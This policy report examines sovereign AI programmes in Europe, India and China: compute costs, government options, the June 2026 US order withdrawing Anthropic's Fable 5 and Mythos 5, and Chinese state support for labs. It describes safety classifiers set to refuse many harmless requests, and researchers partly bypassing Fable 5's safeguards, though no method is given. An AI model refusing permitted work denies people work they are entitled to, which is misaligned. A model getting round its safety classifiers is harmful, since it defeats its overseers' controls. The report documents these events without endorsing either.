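# Sovereign AI labs and national frontier model programmes in Europe, India and China: incentives and likely speed

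## What a national frontier model programme is and what it needs

A national frontier model programme is a government's effort to support the training of a frontier model in its own country with public money, public computing or both. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available anywhere at the time, so the standard rises whenever a leading developer releases a better model. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, counts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI as the leading developers. All five are American companies or belong to one, so governments elsewhere start from behind. Many of these governments work through a state-backed lab, which is a developer that depends on public money, public computing, state shareholders or state orders, regardless of who owns it.

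Officials often call the goal "sovereign AI", which can mean a country's ability to build a model without another state's permission, to run one, or only to keep using one. A ministry that has downloaded a foreign model onto its own servers can run it and keep using it, even if nobody in the country could have built it.

### How developers make a frontier model

The first and longest stage is pretraining. Developers collect a vast body of text and code, split it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and train a neural network to predict each token from the ones before it. The network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. After each batch of predictions, the training software measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Over trillions of tokens, the network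 learns grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning.

The usual measure of this effort is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database of models, contains a rule of thumb for networks in which every parameter takes part in every prediction:

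training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating the corrections to the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 14.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.5 × 10^25 operations (FLOP). Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in this calculation.

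A newly pretrained model can continue text well but is bad at following instructions. Developers next have people or other models compare its answers, and train it to give the preferred kind more often. They then train it on tasks with a checkable result, such as writing a program that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces the successful ones. This last stage has become more important, and it uses chips less efficiently because so much of the time goes to generating attempts.

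Developers run experiments before the final training run. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, regards them as essential because a lab wants to know that its method is sound before committing to a long and costly run. Experiments also take most of the money spent on computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock market filings disclosed their spending on computing for research and development. The final runs behind released models took 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. OpenAI's total was about $5 billion in 2024; the other two spent $216 million and $141 million over roughly comparable twelve-month periods. At these proportions, a government that budgeted only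 for the final run would cover roughly a tenth to a quarter of the computing bill.

Followers might need less computing because they can copy what works from the leaders' papers or use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If that saved a lot of experimentation, followers would put a larger share of their computing into final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

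### Chips, electricity, data, staff and revenue

Training a frontier model requires thousands of specialised processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs) such as Nvidia's H100, connected by a network fast enough for them all to work on one model. A government can buy or rent these chips, but five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026).

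Electricity is a small part of a cluster's cost but often causes much of the delay in building it. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's power draw by multiplying the rated power of its chips by 1.82 to account for the servers around them and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses. For 10,000 H100s at 700 watts each, this gives about 14 megawatts, which many existing industrial sites could supply. The largest clusters need close to a gigawatt at a single site, and Epoch AI finds that developers need about two years to build a data centre of that size. A government that decides today to build one will be training on it in late 2028 or early 2029.

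Data needs are harder to quantify. Much of the raw text is on the public web, but English dominates it. A programme that wants a model to be good in a language with little text online has to digitise archives, license books and broadcasts, or pay people to write. For task training, someone also has to construct realistic problems with reliable ways of checking the answers.

Staff are a large part of the cost of developing a frontier model. In 2024 Epoch AI put research staff at 29–49% of the total, hardware at 47–67% and energy at 2–6%. Computing budgets have grown since, so the staff share may well be lower now. Experienced staff are also scarce, because few people have ever run a very large training job and the leading labs compete for them.

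Finally, a programme needs revenue. A released model soon faces better rivals, so its developer has to pay for a successor while the current model is still earning. According to figures Epoch AI took from press reports, Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion and expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025, and investors covered the difference. Sales then caught up. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, nearly twice the computing and infrastructure expense in its headline. You and Bye (2026) estimate in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026. A lab whose main customer is its own government has no comparable revenue, so the treasury has to provide the money that customers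 and investors otherwise would.

### From GPU-hours to training compute

Public programmes usually hand out computing in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. To compare a grant with a known model, the reader has to convert it:

FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved

The 3,600 converts hours into seconds. The last term is there because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

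A cluster of 10,000 chips running for 100 days provides 24 million GPU-hours (10,000 × 100 × 24). An H100-class chip can do about 10^15 operations per second. If the cluster achieves 40% of that, the total is about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as for the 400-billion-parameter model above. On the same assumptions, each million GPU-hours yields about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

At rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, the range that Denain and Wu use, the run in the example would cost $36 million to $72 million. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, is a comparable real case. Epoch AI's low-precision estimate of its training compute is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put its training cost at a few tens of millions of dollars.

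The estimate depends heavily on the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, which puts the example between 2.6 and 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Denain and Wu assume only 15–35% for pretraining on the H800. Nvidia made this version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. Peak speed also depends on the number format, since a chip does more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. An announcement that quotes a cluster's speed in the least precise format can make the cluster look several times faster than it is for training.

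A total in GPU-hours also does not show how many chips run at once. A thousand chips would need 1,000 days to deliver the same 24 million hours. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would grow about eightyfold before the run ended.

### The size and cost of a leading run

The largest training run known to Epoch AI in 2026 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI. Assuming the same chip speed and 40% use, that is about 350 million GPU-hours, or 145,000 chips running for 100 days. At the rental prices above, this would cost between $0.5 billion and $1 billion. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch AI data up to July 2026, puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of 2023 dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. The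 chart's figures are somewhat lower than the rental estimate, as expected, because they are based on the hardware's purchase price, spread over its life, plus energy.

Both estimates are probably low for December 2026. Leading developers seldom publish their training compute, and Poleg's chart covers only the models for which Epoch AI has a cost estimate. The highest cost on the chart has roughly doubled each year since GPT-4, whereas Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year. Missing models would explain at least part of that gap. If training compute had grown fivefold a year from Grok 4 onward, the largest run would have passed 10^27 FLOP around the end of 2025. A run of that size needs about 290,000 H100-class chips for 100 days, roughly 400 megawatts of power and $1 billion to $2 billion in rent. The trend does not always hold, however. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that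 OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because the company was getting more from the later stages of training.

The final run is again only part of the cost. If the shares that Denain and Wu found hold at this scale, a developer would spend very roughly $2 billion to $11 billion in total on research computing to produce a model of Grok 4's size. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on all its computing and infrastructure, including serving customers, in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

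### Four options for a government

Training a model from scratch gives a country the most control over it. The parameters are stored in the country, where no foreign company can revoke them, the developer has chosen the data, and the team that trained the model can do it again. Chip access, the ability to buy or rent the processors needed to train and run models, remains vulnerable. A country may own its model outright and still need a foreign export licence for the hardware to train the next one. It also faces a capability lag, the time between a leading model reaching a level of performance and the country's own model matching it. Spending enough to close that lag one year does not keep it closed, because the cost of a leading training run is rising 3.5-fold a year. A fixed annual budget that paid for a whole run this year would pay for less than a third of one next year.

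A government can instead adapt an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It can train the model further on its own languages and laws at a small fraction of the original cost and keep sensitive data on domestic machines. A downloaded copy is hard to take back, but the original developer may stop publishing new versions or change the licence. The copy also keeps any flaws or hidden behaviour from the original training. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, by six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks in an October 2026 comparison by Epoch AI. The top open-weight model in that comparison came from Z.ai, a Chinese company. By adapting such a model, India or the EU could replace dependence on American developers with a milder dependence on Chinese ones, since the downloaded copy would keep working.

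A government can also buy model access, which is permission to use a foreign developer's model, usually over the internet. It gets the best capability on the market immediately, pays only for what it uses, and avoids the risk of funding a domestic model that turns out mediocre. For most everyday purposes, few options are better. But the buyer is exposed to an access restriction, which is a limit on model or chip access imposed by a government or the developer. Contracts and local hosting reduce the risk that data leaves the country. They protect less against losing access, because a supplier will usually obey its own government's orders even when they conflict with the contract.

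By pooling resources, states can fund a leading training run that none of them could pay for alone. A group also has more chips and researchers than any one member, and its governments together make a larger first customer. It can use these advantages to train a model, adapt an existing one or bargain for access to someone else's. But the members then depend on each other. They have to agree on where to put the computers, which languages to prioritise and who may use the model, and leading labs elsewhere keep advancing while they negotiate. A partner that pulls out can also leave the others with a large gap in the budget.

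### Why governments want a model of their own

Governments tend to announce all their reasons for a national frontier model programme at once. Those reasons point to different options, so it helps to consider what would satisfy each one.

Security, in the narrow sense, concerns armed forces, intelligence services and operators of critical infrastructure. They need a model they can inspect and run on machines they control. A good open-weight model on a closed network may be enough, unless the task demands the highest capability or the user distrusts a foreign model.

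A government whose motive is industrial policy wants companies, jobs and tax receipts. It wants domestic firms to earn money from AI instead of paying foreign firms for it, and it may care more about a lab's sales than about its place in the rankings. It will also be tempted to keep funding a national company long after a cheaper foreign product has won the market.

Countries have linguistic and cultural reasons to want control over a model's data and behaviour. Foreign developers have little commercial reason to perfect a model in a language whose speakers spend little, and a model's answers on history or religion reflect the choices of those who trained it. Adapting an existing model is often enough to meet these needs, and the hard part is collecting the material to adapt it with.

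Officials admit to prestige less than to any other motive. It is also the motive least served by adapting an existing model, because a leader who wants the country to be seen among the AI powers needs a model with a domestic name and origin. Insisting on training from scratch at a scale too small to produce a competitive model is a telltale sign of this motive.

A country can strongly fear losing access to foreign AI even if it has no wish to build an AI industry and no complaint about the foreign product. Anything that keeps working after the supplier leaves will address this fear, including a stock of open-weight models and the chips to run them. Washington had restricted other countries' access to chips for years. The June 2026 order then cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which extended the worry to the models themselves.

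## The American order that cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone the same day. The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June, before any court had ruled on it. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the US government had never before used export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market.

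### Mythos and the executive order of 2 June

The events leading to the order began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, according to the Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, a skill useful to attackers and defenders alike. Anthropic gave it only to the partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme, and some of these partners were outside the United States. The Next Web reports that the US administration opposed giving more civilian organisations access, while the National Security Agency (NSA) went on using the model.

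On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told the NSA director to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for releasing them. A participating developer can let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

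The order expressly bars reading this section as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. It does not mention foreign partners. The operators it is meant to help are domestic, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and a European agency could not have told from the text whether it might ever count as trusted.

### The launch and the letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 went to the general public with much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block potentially harmful cybersecurity work. Anthropic set them to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. Anyone who defeated all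 the safeguards would have had something close to Mythos 5.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It covered foreign nationals both abroad and inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Businesses that had built products on Fable 5 had no warning, but they could fall back on Anthropic's older, weaker models, which stayed available.

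The letter did not specify the national security concern. Anthropic learned that officials knew of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown cites press reports of a more serious concern, that the bypass gave access to the model's unrestricted abilities, including finding software flaws unknown to the developers and writing code to exploit them.

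Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day. It accepted that the researchers had got past a safeguard, but described the gap as narrow and the flaws the model had found as minor and already known. Later in June, Anthropic gave the tasks in the Amazon report to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model tested could also reproduce the report's one working demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, the order withheld only capabilities that foreign users could get elsewhere, including from a Chinese developer.

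The company also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying, which was to recall a model over one narrow failure. It argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to such bypasses, and that applying that standard to every developer would stop new releases across the industry.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a strong interest in the result, but it reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the safeguards from before and after the affair and considered both versions extraordinarily strong. The best argument for the government is based on what officials could know on 12 June. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Three days after the launch, officials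 had a report of a partial one and may not have been able to tell whether something worse would follow. That is a reasonable argument for taking the model offline while somebody checks, but it does not explain why the order singled out foreigners, since an American criminal could have used the same weakness.

### How remote use became an export

The order focused on foreigners because the department chose to use export law. American export law covers goods, software and technology that leave the country, as well as some transfers that never cross a border. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national in California, for example, counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so an export order could apply to Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

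The department acted through an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that particular exports now need a licence. Normally the department publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check their products against it. The requirement in an is-informed letter takes effect when the company receives it, without a draft rule or a period for public comment.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic, which cited two legal grounds:

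- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

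Treating remote use of a model as an export was new. Earlier attempts to control AI models covered their weights, or trained parameters. One was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce. Anthropic's foreign customers never received the weights of Fable 5. They sent requests over the internet to servers they did not control and got back only the model's answers.

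In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that a foreigner's remote use of cloud software is not an export, provided that no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies relied widely on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the bureau power over remote access. The firm takes the bill as a sign that the bureau lacked this power, but it is at most weak evidence, because legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has.

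The letter also did not fit either of its two legal grounds well. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, but the letter identified no such item. The provision on military intelligence concerns particular countries, yet the licence requirement applied equally to a Canadian or Indian programmer and a Russian officer. Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of foreign intelligence services using these models had a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using that fear to justify a licence requirement covering every foreigner.

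Under a broad reading of the same reasoning, any American company that sells AI services abroad or employs foreign engineers to maintain them could need a licence. Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading, in which the department cared only about models with strong offensive hacking abilities. The department could make that limit explicit by publishing technical thresholds for the models it wants to control.

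Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government over the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, and it called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Its complaint argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, its lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge decided whether remote use of a model can be an export, so the department can try the same theory again.

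### Allied agencies and the G7

The order made no exception for allied governments. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch and was still assessing Anthropic's models when it lost access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also lost access. Both do the kind of defensive work that Anthropic's restricted programme was created to support. An agency without the best tool for finding software flaws must wait for others to share what they find with it, and attackers may find the same flaws in the meantime.

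European leaders commented on the cut-off within days, and some of them soon met Trump at the G7 summit in Evian, France. On 17 June, Trump and the other governments held a joint session there with several AI executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who sat beside or near him. The G7 discussed "trusted partner" status, which the executive order gave to organisations chosen jointly by a developer and the US government for early access. Extending it to allied countries could spare a French or British agency from being treated like any other foreign user.

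Trusted partner status would appeal to an ally because it would cost far less than training a frontier model. But the US government would presumably decide who qualifies and could later withdraw the status, so it would not amount to sovereign AI even in the weakest sense, which is being able to keep using a model.

### The exemption and the withdrawal

Lutnick eased the restrictions in a second letter on 26 June. It exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fortune (2026) reported that the partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. French government agencies still had no access, although a French engineer at one of those companies could use Mythos 5 again.

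The letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This made some sense because the government knew which organisations would have Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to the remaining Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones. A day later it announced that access to both models was back. Digital Policy Alert, a register of government measures, classifies the order as an export ban that lasted from 12 to 30 June.

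In the meantime Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also offered staff and computing for joint research, and said it would report serious bypasses quickly. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of bypasses. In the draft, severity depends on how much capability a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The scale would give officials a firmer basis for action than they had on 12 June.

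None of these changes concerns nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it was unclear what Anthropic had done about access by foreign nationals, the one thing the order had prohibited. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, although the executive order had disclaimed any requirement for such approval four weeks earlier.

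### OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of the exemption. It had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, it first released the models to a small group of partners, having told officials who was taking part. Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as vetted by the government. OpenAI presented the arrangement as a short-term step while the two sides worked out a repeatable process. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

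OpenAI described a request and did not mention an export order. The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of Trump, argues that the request was voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It regards the two episodes together as a de facto licensing system. It has no direct evidence that OpenAI feared a similar order, though the timing makes the inference plausible. The think tank also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. It objects to a power that lacks public rules, disclosure and guaranteed access to the courts.

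Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also raises the suspicion that officials may have wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The treatment of GPT-5.6 is some evidence against this explanation, because the government asked OpenAI to hold that model back even though OpenAI had signed a contract with the Pentagon. However, the government was much gentler with OpenAI, which delayed a launch, than with Anthropic, which had to withdraw a product customers were already using.

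A quiet request may be harder for a foreign government to plan around than a formal order, because a request can delay a model before anyone abroad knows it is ready. An order has a date, a legal basis and a text that lawyers can challenge.

### The rules in December 2026

The June controls have ended, but the executive order still stands. On 3 August, two days after the order's deadline, the White House announced that the government had finished the framework the order called for. It did not disclose the framework's text, its tests or when companies would start using it, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework asks companies to show powerful new models to the government before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

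The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell from the public record which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could no longer test a covered American model before its release.

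Under the executive order, the government can have a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order does not limit how long those partners can then have it before general release, but with GPT-5.6 this phase lasted about twelve days. If a similar phase followed a full 30-day government review, general release would come about six weeks after the model was ready. Foreign users would wait no longer than the American public, but much longer than the American organisations given early access.

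In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary accord, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord deals more with how the companies supervise their own work than with whom they supply.

Legislation could make the government's powers clearer. By August members of Congress had introduced two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress describes as early attempts. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Such a law would give foreign customers more warning and perhaps a right of appeal. It would also give the government firmer legal grounds for cutting them off than it had in June.

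Anthropic has since restricted access voluntarily. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to allow time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if necessary.

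In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he wants companies to slow down enough to handle the current stage safely.

The pause on general release applies to Americans and foreigners alike and covers only new models, so existing customers lose no access. But if Anthropic again gives its best model to selected partners first, as it did with Mythos in April, a foreign ministry or cybersecurity agency that wants the newest capability will have to be one of those partners or wait.

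## How the Chinese state directs AI labs

Private companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu train most of China's leading models, and their managers decide what to train and when. But these companies need capital, computing power, electricity and customers, and they need official permission to launch a chatbot, list their shares or sell themselves to a foreign buyer. Beijing can use each of these needs to influence their pace. Few of its policies work as abruptly as the American order of June 2026, and most speed the labs up.

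### National plans

China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued the AI Plus policy in August 2025. It covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, welfare, public administration and international cooperation. Its main numerical targets concern the use of AI, and its paragraph on improving the models themselves is four sentences long. The targets are for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The policy does not define that rate, and some press coverage has overstated the targets. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes the 2030 target as integrating AI into 90% of the economy.

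China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan at its session of 5 to 12 March 2026, according to the defence publisher Janes. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, has a chapter on computing, algorithms and data in which the government promises to buy and lease computing services, lower computing costs for small firms and study the feasibility of very large AI clusters. Elsewhere in the plan, the government promises companies a larger tax deduction for research, more national research projects and a greater say in science policy.

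Neither document contains a budget for AI. A national plan in China is largely an instruction to ministries, provinces and cities, which write their own measures and find much of the money. One such measure, the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, includes a goal of selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises. The industry minister told the March session that AI in manufacturing was mandatory, according to City News Service's *As China Maps the Future, AI Keeps Popping Up Everywhere*. This kind of pressure on factories creates customers for AI labs.

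### Investment funds and share listings

In January 2025 state investors set up a national AI industry fund with about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion). Two months later officials announced the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund, which they hoped would mobilise about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years. That would average 50 billion yuan a year, spread across AI, quantum computing, hydrogen energy and other technologies.

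Cities and even urban districts also invest. The technology fund of Chongchuan, a district of Nantong near Shanghai, was only two years old when Zhipu became its first investment to go public, according to the Nantong government's *Baoyue Lake FoF celebrates IPO milestone* (2026). At the end of August 2026, Zhipu's shares were trading at about ten times their issue price. Gains like that encourage other local funds to look for similar startups, but local officials also have reason to avoid startups that might lose public money. The State Council addressed this fear in the AI Plus policy by calling for better ways to evaluate and sell state investments and to share their risks.

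The state can also help a lab raise money without investing in it. A mainland company must file with the China Securities Regulatory Commission before it lists in Hong Kong. Zhipu filed in July 2025, received confirmation in mid-December and listed on 8 January 2026. Caixin (2026) reported in June that Zhipu planned a second listing, on Shanghai's STAR Market for technology companies, to raise 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion), mainly for developing models. MiniMax was considering the same step. Regulators can clear or delay a sale of that size, which gives them more influence over a lab's budget than most of the funds that own its shares.

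### Vouchers, cheap power and state orders

Local governments issue computing vouchers that cover part of a company's bill for renting AI chips. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of them in July 2025, about $84 million at the time. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, that would buy 28 to 56 million GPU-hours, enough for one or two training runs on the scale of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the city intended the vouchers for many companies, so they are more useful to a startup adapting an existing model than to a lab trying to train a frontier model.

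Electricity subsidies are smaller still for any one cluster. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips. A cluster of 10,000 H100-class chips draws about 14 megawatts, or 123 million kilowatt-hours a year. Halving its bill would save about 31 million yuan ($4.5 million) a year, assuming a price of 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The requirement to use Chinese chips probably matters more than the saving, because those chips generally use more electricity for the same work and the subsidy removes one reason to prefer foreign ones.

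Government orders give a lab revenue and a reference to show other customers. The government promises in the five-year plan to buy more domestically developed technology and to bring language models into public administration in a "safe, prudent, and orderly manner". State bodies often want a model on their own machines, so most of their orders to Zhipu probably fall under what it calls on-premises deployment. That category brought in 534 million yuan in 2025, almost three-quarters of Zhipu's revenue. The figure also includes sales to private buyers, and no single customer provided more than a tenth of the total.

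### Registration, travel and takeovers

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Under a technical standard published in 2024, the developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions in a set it should refuse, and no more than 5% in a set it should answer. The regulator had registered 346 services by March 2025.

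Registration can delay a launch, but a lab can train a model and use it in its own research before registering anything. Regulatory pressure may be increasing. In 2025 the State Council wrote of optimising the security assessment and filing system, whereas the 2026 plan calls for strengthening algorithm registration and security assessment.

Officials also try to keep expertise in the country. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore, for a reported $2 billion or more, and within weeks China's Commerce Ministry announced that it would examine the deal. Such measures make it harder for American companies to acquire Chinese know-how, but they also cut researchers off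 from colleagues abroad. Founders who doubt that Beijing would allow a foreign sale also have to rely more on a stock market listing, which regulators control too.

### Zhipu's state shareholders and its accounts

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, is the clearest example of a private lab with state shareholders because it now has to publish accounts. A team from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded it in 2019, and its early backers included the private technology companies Meituan and Ant Group. In July 2025 two state-owned Shanghai investors, Pudong Venture Capital and Zhangjiang Group, invested 1 billion yuan ($140 million), according to Liu and Jia (2025). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) lists Beijing's state-owned capital among the eleven cornerstone investors, which agreed in advance to buy shares in the Hong Kong listing.

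None of this gives the state a formal controlling stake in Zhipu. The largest block of shares, just under 30% in July 2026, belongs to a group of founders and their holding vehicles who have agreed to vote together, according to *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), a stock market announcement by Knowledge Atlas Technology, Zhipu's registered name. A Chinese company has reasons to listen to officials whatever stake the state holds, but the shareholder register does not suggest that officials run the lab.

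The 1 billion yuan from Shanghai was useful, but it covered only about three months of Zhipu's spending at the rate of the first half of 2025, when the company used about 327 million yuan in cash a month. Its results since then show why it needed much more.

| Million yuan | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 312 | 724 | 954 |
| Research and development | 2,195 | 3,180 | 2,131 |
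| Adjusted loss | 2,466 | 3,182 | 1,964 |
| Reported loss | 2,958 | 4,718 | 2,072 |

The adjusted loss is a better guide to how much cash the business uses, because the reported loss for 2025 includes a non-cash charge of 937 million yuan from a change in the book value of earlier investors' shares.

Direct subsidies look small beside these losses. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* lists 14.8 million yuan of "other income", where companies often record government grants. Even if all of it came from the state, it would equal only 0.5% of research spending. Deferred income, which can include grants a company has received but not yet counted, was another 180 million yuan. Some help would not appear in either line, such as a voucher that lowers the price of rented chips, but it would have to be very large to change the conclusion that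 investors and lenders, not grants, pay for Zhipu's research.

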